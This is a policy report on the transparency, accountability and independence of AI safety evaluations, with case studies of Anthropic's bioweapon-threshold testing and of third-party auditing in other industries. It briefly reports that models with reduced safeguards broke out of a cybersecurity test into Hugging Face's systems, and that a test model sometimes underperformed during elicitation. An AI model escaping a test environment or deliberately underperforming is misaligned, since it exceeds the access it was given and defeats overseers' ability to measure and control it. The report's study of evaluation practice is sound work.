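# Gaps in the transparency, accountability and independence of AI safety evaluations

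## How AI safety evaluations are done and where the three gaps lie

AI safety evaluations test whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful, whether it tends to, and whether its safeguards work. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, run these tests during training and before release, and sometimes invite outsiders to run others. The tests cover subjects including help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and deception of the people who oversee a model. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what restrictions.

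By autumn 2026, California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, but Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that many questions remained open about the state of the science and the independence of the field. Three gaps recur in the debate: outsiders often cannot learn what a test involved or found, often nobody has to act on a bad result, and evaluators often depend on the company they assess.

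### One test from start to finish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, describes a new model in more than 200 pages. The model comes in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1, which is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and is for vetted users.

The testing starts from a defined threat. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defines two levels of chemical and biological danger. A model reaches the lower level, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the few world-leading experts whose skill is now the main barrier to novel weapons. Anthropic had already treated earlier models as having CB-1 abilities, so the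 open question was whether Mythos 5.1 reached CB-2.

Since nobody can safely test whether a model can create a new weapon, evaluators choose stand-in tasks. In one, from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, the model receives RNA sequences, each with a number from an unnamed laboratory measurement. It must predict the numbers for further sequences and then design new sequences that would score as high as possible. The task is harmless, but many ways of making a dangerous agent involve sequence design, and Anthropic treats success as a necessary but not sufficient sign of danger. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology, so the model's results can be compared with theirs. Dyno has never published the sequences, so the answers are unlikely to have been in the model's training data.

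A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers' efforts to bring it out, known as elicitation, fell short. For the RNA task, Anthropic gave the model two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), and ran eight attempts. The human participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours. In a second condition, the model had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports of an earlier model's attempts. It did better on every measure, so its score in the basic condition was not the highest it could achieve.

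Refusals complicate elicitation further, because a model that declines dangerous requests will look less capable than it is. For several other tests, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version without the training that makes the model decline. Even so, it occasionally refused or underperformed. Anthropic also suspected that this version showed some weaknesses more strongly than the finished model, which modestly lowered the company's confidence in its conclusions. Testing without safeguards can also be dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards got out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

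Dyno gave the results a prediction score and a design score. The prediction score is a Spearman correlation, which measures how closely the model's ranking of the sequences matches the true ranking. The design score is the true value of the best sequence the model proposed. Anthropic's lower benchmark was an average above the 75th percentile of the human participants, and its higher benchmark was an average above the best participant. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower benchmark on both scores. At prediction, it also beat the 90th-percentile human, and one of its runs beat every human. Anthropic concluded that the model matched the top performers in the American job market on this kind of task.

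It nevertheless decided, mainly on human judgment, that Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2. Experts worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means the rare insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, a third gave it 0, and no expert gave it a 4. Reviewers described over-optimistic plans, mistakes that only a specialist would catch, and few new ideas. Another exercise gave some evidence to the contrary. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease, and the graders could not reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from those of general microbiologists.

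There is no published formula for reaching a verdict from this mixture. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the successor model's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the successor had not crossed CB-2 either, but asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

### The release decision and the documents

A model that crosses a capability threshold can still be released. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, sets out the usual procedure. The developer first assesses whether the model crosses a threshold. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic kept the CB-1 protections for its new model. These include classifiers (programs that screen exchanges as they happen), limits on who may bypass them, and security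 against theft of the model. Anthropic also restricted help with some biology research that has both peaceful and dangerous uses, although it had judged that the model fell short of CB-2.

That same month, OpenAI reached the opposite verdict in cybersecurity. Its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the company's "Critical" threshold in that field, and that releasing it required stronger safeguards. Companies less often withhold a model outright. Anthropic at first kept its earlier model Claude Mythos from the public, and Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* attributes the decision to the model's ability to give attackers unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser.

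Most of what outsiders know about AI safety evaluations comes from two kinds of document. A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out the risks a developer tests for and what it will do at each threshold. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its test results, its safeguards and the reasoning behind its release. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports that cover all its models together.

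The developer writes these documents and can revise the policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI began rewriting its framework after Astra neared the critical cyber threshold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Revisions can reflect better knowledge, and these two do not necessarily loosen the rules, but each company still decides where to set the thresholds that restrain it.

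System cards also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that, on some topics, passed the user's query to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). By early August, it had cut the biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anyone still relying on the June card would then have misjudged the strength of those safeguards.

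### Who contributes what

Developers do most of the testing. They know their models best and have versions that nobody else can use. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. Outside organizations contribute expertise and sometimes a second opinion. The non-profit METR tested whether Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the commercial firms Deloitte and Signature Science helped build virology tests.

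Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits pre-release tests by both bodies with finding safety problems that developers then addressed. Government testers may also be able to draw on classified knowledge, and the Frontier Model Forum says developers may lack the data or expertise to test alone on classified subjects.

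"Third-party testing" covers different jobs. The Forum distinguishes between confirmation, in which outsiders check the developer's own work; robustness testing, in which they apply methods of their choosing; and supplementation, in which they provide the developer with skill or capacity. Dyno's part in the RNA task was closest to supplementation, because Dyno supplied the problem and graded the answers, while Anthropic set the benchmarks and drew the conclusion. The system card contains no outside organization's own verdict on CB-2.

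In a forum post, Buck, of the AI safety organization Redwood, also distinguishes between generating facts and analyzing evidence. The UK institute generates facts when it measures a dangerous ability, while the organization SaferAI analyzes existing evidence to rate companies' risk management. Buck doubts that the same organization should do both, since they require different skills.

Brundage and colleagues offer definitions that keep these activities apart:

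- **Evaluation** is any activity that measures, characterizes or analyzes the properties of AI systems or of the organizations that operate them.
- **Verification** is the activity of confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true.
- **An audit** is a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, which gives assurance that stated information is accurate, that the organization meets the applicable standards, or both. For frontier AI the paper adds that the auditor must be a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information.

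Running the RNA task is an evaluation. Verification would mean checking that Anthropic made eight attempts with the model version and budget it stated. In an audit, the auditor would also examine records, interview staff, and assess whether the company had followed its framework and whether the evidence supported its conclusion on CB-2. The term "audit" does not yet guarantee this much scrutiny, because no standard exists for a rigorous audit, as Krywko noted in September 2026 in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

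### The three gaps

Transparency means that outsiders can learn what evaluators tested, how they tested it, and what they found. Accountability means that someone must answer for a result and act on it. Independence means that evaluators do not depend on the developer for their selection, funding, access or freedom to publish. A gap exists when any of these conditions fails, which can happen even when the other two are met.

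In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to release a model when a laboratory discovers that the model can take control of the pumps in a waterworks.

Suppose a public agency chooses the laboratory that evaluates a model, pays it, and guarantees its access to the model. The laboratory reports a fault to the agency, the agency blocks the release, and the developer repairs the fault. A secrecy law keeps all of this from the public. Only transparency is missing, because the evaluator was independent and the developer had to act.

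Now suppose the law permits publication, and the laboratory publishes its method and finding in full. Only accountability is missing if no rule obliges anyone to respond and the developer releases the model unchanged.

In the last version, the developer picks the laboratory, pays it, decides which version of the model it can test, and can veto its report. The developer allows everything to be published, including the contract, and is legally required to repair the fault. The public knows the result and the pumps are safe, but nobody can tell whether a laboratory with wider access, or one paid by someone else, would have found a second fault. This is an independence gap, even though the evaluator was honest and the developer behaved well.

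Anthropic was fairly transparent about its CB-2 decision. It disclosed the tasks, budgets, scores and many of its own doubts, but not what evidence would have changed its verdict. It also selected the outside contributors and made the final judgment itself. This doesn't show that the judgment was wrong, but outsiders who want to rely on it must trust the company on those points.

### Why publication alone cannot close the gaps

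Developers could publish more about their evaluations. According to Brundage and colleagues, public documents rarely give the precise conditions of an evaluation or reveal whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. But some details should stay private. Developers already withhold parts of their chemical, biological and nuclear threat models, because a full account of how a model might help an attacker could itself help one. Other details are commercial secrets. Anthropic removed many measures of how far AI speeds up the company's own research from the public version of its August risk report. Some tests would also become less useful if they were published. If Dyno released its RNA sequences, for example, the next model could learn the answers.

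Repeating a test from a published description is also hard. According to the Frontier Model Forum, replication may require a nearly identical version of the model and the original procedures, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. It may be infeasible where the techniques expose sensitive information or company property. Even perfect disclosure would not address the gaps in accountability and independence. In the waterworks case, the fault once stayed in place despite full publication, and another time the developer remained in charge of its own examiner.

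The usual alternative is to let outsiders see the private evidence and publish their conclusions. OpenAI moved toward this in November 2026, when it announced that staff from four organizations would become "embedded assessors", though many researchers criticized the program as too restrictive (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Under such arrangements, readers who cannot see the evidence have to rely on the evaluator instead of the developer, so they need to know who chose the evaluator, who paid, and who could edit the report. Developers usually settle these matters in individually negotiated contracts, and Brundage and colleagues observe that the public rarely sees the terms.

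### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on the three gaps is scattered and uneven. Economic theory and a field experiment in another industry address what happens when the inspected party chooses and pays the inspector, but their findings may not fully apply to AI. Reviewers have scored developers' published documents, a method that measures disclosure better than conduct. Close readings of individual reports check whether the results support the claims. Funding records and contract terms provide evidence on independence. Evidence on accountability comes from a detailed investigation of a single case, the Hugging Face break-in, and from a study of how companies responded to outside findings. Laws and government agreements set out what developers must do, but developers do not always comply.

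## Why it matters who chooses and pays the auditor: theory and a field experiment

Outside auditors usually work for the company they audit. In every market that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of when they wrote *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the audited company hired its auditor directly. AI developers now have much the same arrangement with outside evaluators, but most research on its effects comes from credit ratings, financial auditing and pollution control.

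### How the client's choice can distort an audit

People rely on audits when they cannot inspect a company themselves. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng) quotes DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality as the joint probability that the auditor discovers a breach and reports it. A company with something to hide benefits from an auditor who is weak at either task, and it can choose such an auditor if it makes the selection itself. The auditor wants to keep that client and attract others, and leniency helps with both. Investors and regulators can't easily punish leniency, because a clean report looks the same whether the inspection was careful or careless.

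Fear of exposure may hold the auditor back. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) mathematically models the trade-off between fees and reputation for credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a bond or other debt is to default. In the model, the issuer of the debt approaches an agency, which investigates and receives a good or bad signal that is right more often than not. The agency then proposes a rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Issuers have little reason to buy a bad rating, so an honest agency with bad news may earn nothing. But if the agency gives a good rating and the debt defaults, its reputation suffers.

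Let F be the fee, q the probability that the signal is right, p the probability that a bad investment defaults, and R the cost of a damaged reputation. The model starts from even odds that an investment is good, and good investments never default. After a bad signal, the chance that a default will expose an inflated rating is therefore q × p, and the agency profits from inflating the rating whenever F is greater than q × p × R. If the signal is right 80 percent of the time and a quarter of bad investments default, that chance is 20 percent, and the agency will stay honest only if a damaged reputation would cost it more than five times the fee.

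The model predicts that agencies will favor clients who bring large or repeated business, since more income is at stake. It also predicts more rating inflation in booms, when defaults are rarer and more investors take ratings at face value. Competition can make things worse, because an issuer that dislikes one agency's rating can try another and publish only the better one. Paying the agency before the rating is known removes its reason to inflate the rating, but issuers can still hide bad ratings unless the rules require them to publish every rating. Guaranteed payment may also give agencies less reason to do careful work.

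All of this assumes that the auditor knows the truth and distorts it, but bias can also be unconscious. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, who argued that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Fines and bonuses can deter an auditor who is lying, but they may have little effect on one who sincerely reads ambiguous evidence in the client's favor. Unconscious bias calls for weakening the auditor's tie to the client or using measurements that leave less to judgment.

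### The Gujarat experiment

It is hard to measure how much auditors distort their results, because outsiders seldom know what an audit should have found. Duflo and colleagues solved this problem in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, by sending engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year and sample the plant's air and water emissions. The rules required audit teams to be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper one at a typical textile plant would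 have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose 233 of them by lot for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. For the audit years 2009 and 2010, the new system worked as follows:

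- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool that the researchers had raised. In the first year it was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small margin.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced return visits, known as back-checks, to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings. Half of these visits took place within ten days of the audit.
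- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect it. The auditors had reported 93 percent of these plants as within the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but the engineers found 59 percent above it. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73 percent between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' figures. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

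The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Auditors still placed 39 percent of plants in the band just below the particulate limit, while the engineers placed only 14 percent there. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest auditors.

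Plants under the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than that of the other plants. This result is weaker than the one on false reports. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system also widened the gap. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11, although the plants' records of violations gave them reason to think those readings were genuine.

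Nearly all the reductions came from the worst polluters, probably because they had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator used its harshest penalties, threatening closure or cutting off utilities, in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where the plant was less than 50 percent over.

### Why the trial cannot single out one rule

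The researchers tested the rules as a package because 473 plants were too few to try each rule separately. The results therefore don't separate the effects of random assignment, the central pool, the back-checks and the accuracy bonus. The fee was also nearly double what plants usually paid, which makes the effect of each rule even harder to isolate. The 80 percent figure comes from the last season of the second year, when every part of the package was in force, so it isn't evidence that central payment alone makes auditors honest.

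The experiment offers some clues about the effect of each part of the new system. Auditors under the new system reported higher pollution even before the bonus was introduced. Their readings rose by about another quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, but the researchers did not assign the bonus randomly, so another change at that time could have contributed. There is also tentative evidence that auditors under the old system became more accurate after engineers had recently back-checked one of their plants.

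Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could take a higher fee without changing how they audit. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. Random assignment would also fail if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

That interdependence is a problem for governments that want a cheaper version. *The plumbing of third party audits* (2017), a post on a development blog, objected that the trial had shown the value of a double audit run by enthusiastic researchers, which weak public agencies would struggle to maintain. Gujarat kept part of the design. In 2015 the state introduced software that assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed cost, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the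 research network to which the four economists belong. The case study doesn't report how accurate audits have been under the statewide scheme. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also adopted random assignment in national rules, but left audit fees to later guidelines. The rules still list audits assigned by a project's own proponent among an auditor's duties.

### Credit ratings and financial audits

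Studies of credit ratings mostly fit the theory. Among those that Bolton and colleagues review, He, Qian and Strahan found that agencies rated large issuers of complex debt more favorably, and Becker and Milbourn found that corporate bond ratings got worse as the agency Fitch became a stronger competitor. Ashcraft and colleagues found that ratings of mortgage-backed securities were least accurate at the peak of the property boom. Strobl and Xia, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, came closer to isolating the effect of payment. They compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. None of these researchers could randomly assign agencies to issuers, so other differences between clients or periods may explain some of the results.

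Cole and Cooley (2014), in *Rating Agencies*, dispute the usual view that the main problem is issuers paying for ratings. In their model, an agency depends on its reputation and gives sound ratings whoever pays, although issuers can still hide ratings they dislike. They put more of the blame on regulators, who for decades had used approved agencies' ratings to limit what banks, pension funds and money market funds could hold. An investor who needs a high rating to satisfy a rule may care less about whether it is accurate. Cole and Cooley add that large investors would have their own interests if they paid instead. One weakness of their argument is that the model assumes an investigation fully reveals the risk, which removes the ambiguity that makes bias more likely. Another is that Cooley had served on the board of managers of the rating agency Standard & Poor's and was still a consultant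 to it, as the paper discloses.

Reforms in financial auditing have generally left clients in charge of paying their auditors. In 2002 the United States put the auditors of public companies under a new oversight board and restricted the other services they could sell to those clients. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, also supported requiring companies to change auditors, but the law did not include this requirement. The European Union later required companies to change audit firms periodically. Research on whether such rules improve audits has had mixed results.

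Client-paid audits can also be good. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, judged the accuracy of financial audit opinions to be "extraordinarily high", even though inspectors had found deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they examined. The losses in market value when companies disclosed major corrections to their accounts came to only about 0.025 percent of the market's average annual value. This measure leaves out undiscovered errors, but it counts against the idea that client payment makes an audit worthless.

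Auditors do not always treat larger clients more gently either. *Does Size Matter?* (2000), a study of local audit offices, found that among companies in possible financial distress, auditors were more likely to warn that the larger ones might fail. It attributes this to auditors protecting their reputations. This fits the theory, because a large client pays more in fees but its collapse may also do more damage to the auditor's reputation.

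Even in Gujarat, some honest auditors stayed in business. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms at plants that had chosen their own auditors. Fifteen reported too little pollution on average, seven of them by a statistically significant margin, but the worst firms were far less accurate than the best. More accurate firms seemed to earn higher fees, perhaps because clean plants hired them to show the regulator that the plants were complying. With so few firms, the difference in fees could be chance. If it is real, a reputation for honesty had some commercial value in this market, though not enough to make most audits reliable.

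These findings indicate that client payment is a risk whose size depends on the conditions auditors work under. Auditors of public companies are inspected and must check accounts against detailed rules, and a client's bankruptcy can reveal their mistakes. Gujarat's auditors had little to fear under the old system, because the regulator rarely read their reports closely.

### How well the argument carries over to AI

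*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) applies the credit-rating argument to AI. It argues that because developers choose and pay their evaluators, evaluators have a reason to produce flattering findings to win repeat business. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises the same objection to proposals for licensed private verifiers. Both reason from incentives and from other industries, but AI evaluation differs from those industries in ways that could make the problem better or worse.

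Evaluators of frontier models have very few potential clients, so one who offends a developer may lose a large part of the available work. A Gujarat auditor who lost one plant could look for work at hundreds of others. Ending payment by developers would not make evaluators fully independent, because even unpaid evaluators need developers to give them access. Kalkar and colleagues observe that independent evaluation depends on the goodwill of a small group of companies.

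The effects of having few evaluators are less certain. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, fewer rating agencies mean fewer chances to shop for a good verdict. An evaluator with rare expertise may also be hard to replace and have a valuable reputation to protect. But a developer that can skip outside evaluation, or rely on its own staff, can avoid a strict evaluator without finding a lenient one. A law requiring a favorable verdict would remove that option, but it could also create the kind of demand that Cole and Cooley blame for poor ratings, from buyers who want the certificate more than the information.

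AI evaluators also lack a settled standard of measurement. In Gujarat, the particulate limit was 150 milligrams per cubic meter, and a second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment. Some AI tests come close to this. Another laboratory could rerun Dyno's RNA task and compare the scores, but it could not check Anthropic's CB-2 verdict that way. Two honest evaluators could disagree about how hard to push a model or how much weight to give a clumsy but workable plan. This leaves more room for unconscious bias than a pollution reading does, and makes an accuracy bonus hard to design. A bonus for agreeing with a second evaluator might reward both for making the same conventional assumptions.

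Reputation is a weaker restraint when mistakes stay hidden. Debt defaults are public, but a dangerous ability that evaluators missed may go unused, or someone may use it without anyone tracing the harm back to the model. By the time harm occurs, the developer may have changed the safeguards or replaced the model, so nobody can tell whether the original test was wrong. Some failures come to light, as the Hugging Face break-in did. In the earlier numerical example, every default exposed the agency, and a reputational loss of more than five times the fee kept it honest. If only one failure in ten were traced back to the evaluator, the loss would have to exceed fifty times the fee.

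## What scored reviews find in developers' published documents

Several research groups have scored what AI developers publish about their models, item by item. Their reviews give the broadest evidence on transparency because reviewers ask the same questions about many companies.

A scored review starts with a list of questions, called indicators, and a rule for what counts as a satisfactory answer. Reviewers gather evidence from public documents and sometimes from the companies. They then score each answer and combine the scores into a total. Choices at every step affect which company ranks highest.

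### How a developer earns a point

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The indicators cover the data and computing power that go into a foundation model (a general-purpose model that other products build on), how it is tested and released, and how customers use it. Seven companies reported on their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers compiled reports from public sources with help from an AI search agent.

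Google was one of the seven. One indicator covers whether developers that crawl the web for training data name the crawler and explain how website owners can opt out. Google pointed to a public list of its crawlers and explained that one of them, Googlebot, follows robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website crawlers may visit. It also described Google-Extended, which lets publishers control whether their pages are used to train future Gemini models. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which gives the scorers' reasons, shows that Google earned the point for disclosing the crawler's name and how to opt out.

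Two members of the team scored each company on each indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4 percent of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company then received its draft scores and could respond.

Another indicator is whether the developer evaluated the model's risks before release and published the results at release. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned that point; Google did not. A company's total score rises as much for naming its web crawler as for publishing a risk evaluation. Only five of the 100 indicators are in the section on risks, so readers can learn little about a company's safety testing from its overall score.

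A developer can earn a point without supplying the information. If another company holds a figure, such as the energy used by a rented data center, the developer can earn the point by saying so and naming that company. The developer generally also earns the point if a contract forbids disclosure and it explains the restriction clearly.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgment. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. It also sent them a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then reviewed the evidence, which covered 37 indicators in six domains. Each expert gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each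 domain and then averaged the six domains.

Expert grading lets reviewers give a risk evaluation more weight than a crawler's name. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how closely the experts agreed. Yes-or-no scoring is easier to check, but developers earn points for whatever the indicators list.

### Published results, unpublished settings

Developers publish test results much more often than the details needed to repeat the tests. To count a test as reproducible, Wan and colleagues required the developer to publish both the code and the prompts. They found the following among the 13 companies:

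| What the company tested | Published results | Published code and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's capabilities | 12 | 2 |
| The model's risks | 4 | 1 |
| The effect of safeguards added in training | 3 | 0 |

IBM was the only company to publish a reproducible risk evaluation. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer during training.

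The missing settings matter because they can change the result, as the more generous conditions did in Anthropic's RNA task. But a zero for reproducibility isn't always a fault. A developer may withhold prompts to keep a test safe and usable, or because it prefers not to be checked, and both get the same score on this indicator.

Wan and colleagues suggest that developers publish far more capability results than risk results because high capability scores help sell a model, while published risks could help people who sue the company. Five of the 13 developers named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks, but Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba did not.

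A year later, the Future of Life Institute panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment. All three had described how they drew out their models' abilities, such as by testing helpful-only versions. The panel was harsher on xAI, which had published no data on whether its models could automate AI research. It gave F grades to the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek and to the French company Mistral, which had published little that the reviewers could assess.

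The reviewers also found that none of the leading companies had run a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on whether people can do more harm with a model's help, for the models under review. Almost none had obtained an independent review of its safety evaluations. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to a model's use inside the company, and it said this testing finished after a period of broad internal use. Outside tests that come this late can inform the decision to release a model to the public, but they can't protect against dangers that arise while employees are using it before then.

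### What safety frameworks commit companies to

A test result is easier to judge if the developer has stated beforehand how it will respond. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the frameworks of 12 companies do this. The reviewers work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and recorded supporting quotations and their reasoning for each score.

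Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The reviewers acknowledge that low scores were perhaps inevitable in a field with so little experience of managing its risks. To see how much companies could already do, they took the best score any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that matched all of these would score 54 percent.

The gap between the best existing practices and the median company was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. A company that combined the best existing practices would score 75 percent there, while the median company scored 20 percent. Anthropic scored 75 percent for describing an executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Companies could copy such arrangements from other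 industries without waiting for better AI science. In risk analysis, the best existing practices combined would score only 39 percent, perhaps because the methods are still being developed.

Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Under SaferAI's standard, companies should state this limit as a probability and severity of harm, but they tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how they would measure them. Many also reserved the right to decide later, writing that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development. Several judged their risks relative to competitors', which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its policy.

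Vague wording weakens accountability as well as transparency. If a company promises to stop at a measurable threshold, outsiders who can see the result can tell whether it kept its promise, but almost any decision is consistent with a promise to consider stopping. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for helping companies improve their risk management than for holding them to account.

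Their review checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company carried it out. The review is also becoming outdated, because several companies have since revised their frameworks. But the Future of Life Institute panel still found some of the same problems in 2026. Thresholds were rarely numerical, OpenAI's leaders could override the company's safety advisory group, and it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the agreement of its top executives.

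### Developers and outsiders on social impact

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares developers' reports with those of outsiders on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the work of people who label data or moderate content. The original preprint covers 186 reports that developers issued when releasing models and 183 sources from after release, 152 of them entirely from third parties. A later conference version compares the same 186 reports with 248 third-party sources.

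Developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously, but they could not supply everything the developers left out. Only developers can reliably report where their data came from, what training cost, or how they treat the workers who moderate content.

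The team also interviewed model developers at companies and nonprofits, who said that organizations give such disclosures low priority unless they help a product win customers or a regulation requires them. This fits Wan and colleagues' commercial explanation for the shortage of risk results. It also suggests that outside research alone won't fill the gap, since developers have little reason to release the missing facts.

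The way the team chose its sources probably exaggerates the contrast between developers and outsiders somewhat. The team collected developers' release reports whether or not they discussed social impact, but found most outside papers by searching for the seven topics. An outside paper on bias will say more about bias than a general announcement of a new model. The team also included only peer-reviewed papers from those searches, which favored more careful work.

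The comparison also does not show that outsiders test dangerous capabilities more thoroughly than developers do. Reuel and colleagues left reports from METR, the UK AI Security Institute and similar bodies out of their numerical data because those reports mostly concern other subjects, such as biosecurity. An academic can test a public model for bias with modest resources, but testing whether a model helps with biological weapons may require rare expertise and access to versions without safeguards. Outsiders may therefore not have the same advantage in testing dangerous capabilities as they do in testing for bias.

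### What reports leave out about the evaluators

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) checked how much 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 revealed about the evaluators, including their selection, pay and access. The sample included reports by developers and by outside evaluators. The team scored each report on nine elements, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a thorough account.

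The reports scored highest for describing their limitations (an average of 1.30) and what they had evaluated (1.25). They averaged only 0.35 on access and resources, where 13 of the 20 gave no information and none gave a thorough account. The average for integrity, which covers how evaluators were chosen and paid and whether they had conflicts of interest, was 0.15.

Only three reports earned any credit for integrity, and all came from developers (two from Google and one from Cohere). Even these mostly described arrangements with people who took the tests for comparison with the model, and contained little information about the evaluators. The seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes all scored zero, which means they left out the information readers would need to confirm that these evaluators were independent.

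This doesn't mean the evaluators had something to hide. The team also interviewed ten people who design evaluations, write reports or study the field. One explained that writers may lack time, or may think technical details are enough to show the quality of their work. Several said people in the field judge evaluators informally, by their reputation and past work. This is easier for insiders than for legislators or the public.

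Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 laws, guidelines and company policies. Only two called for reports to describe evaluators' access and resources, and eight called for disclosures about the integrity of the process.

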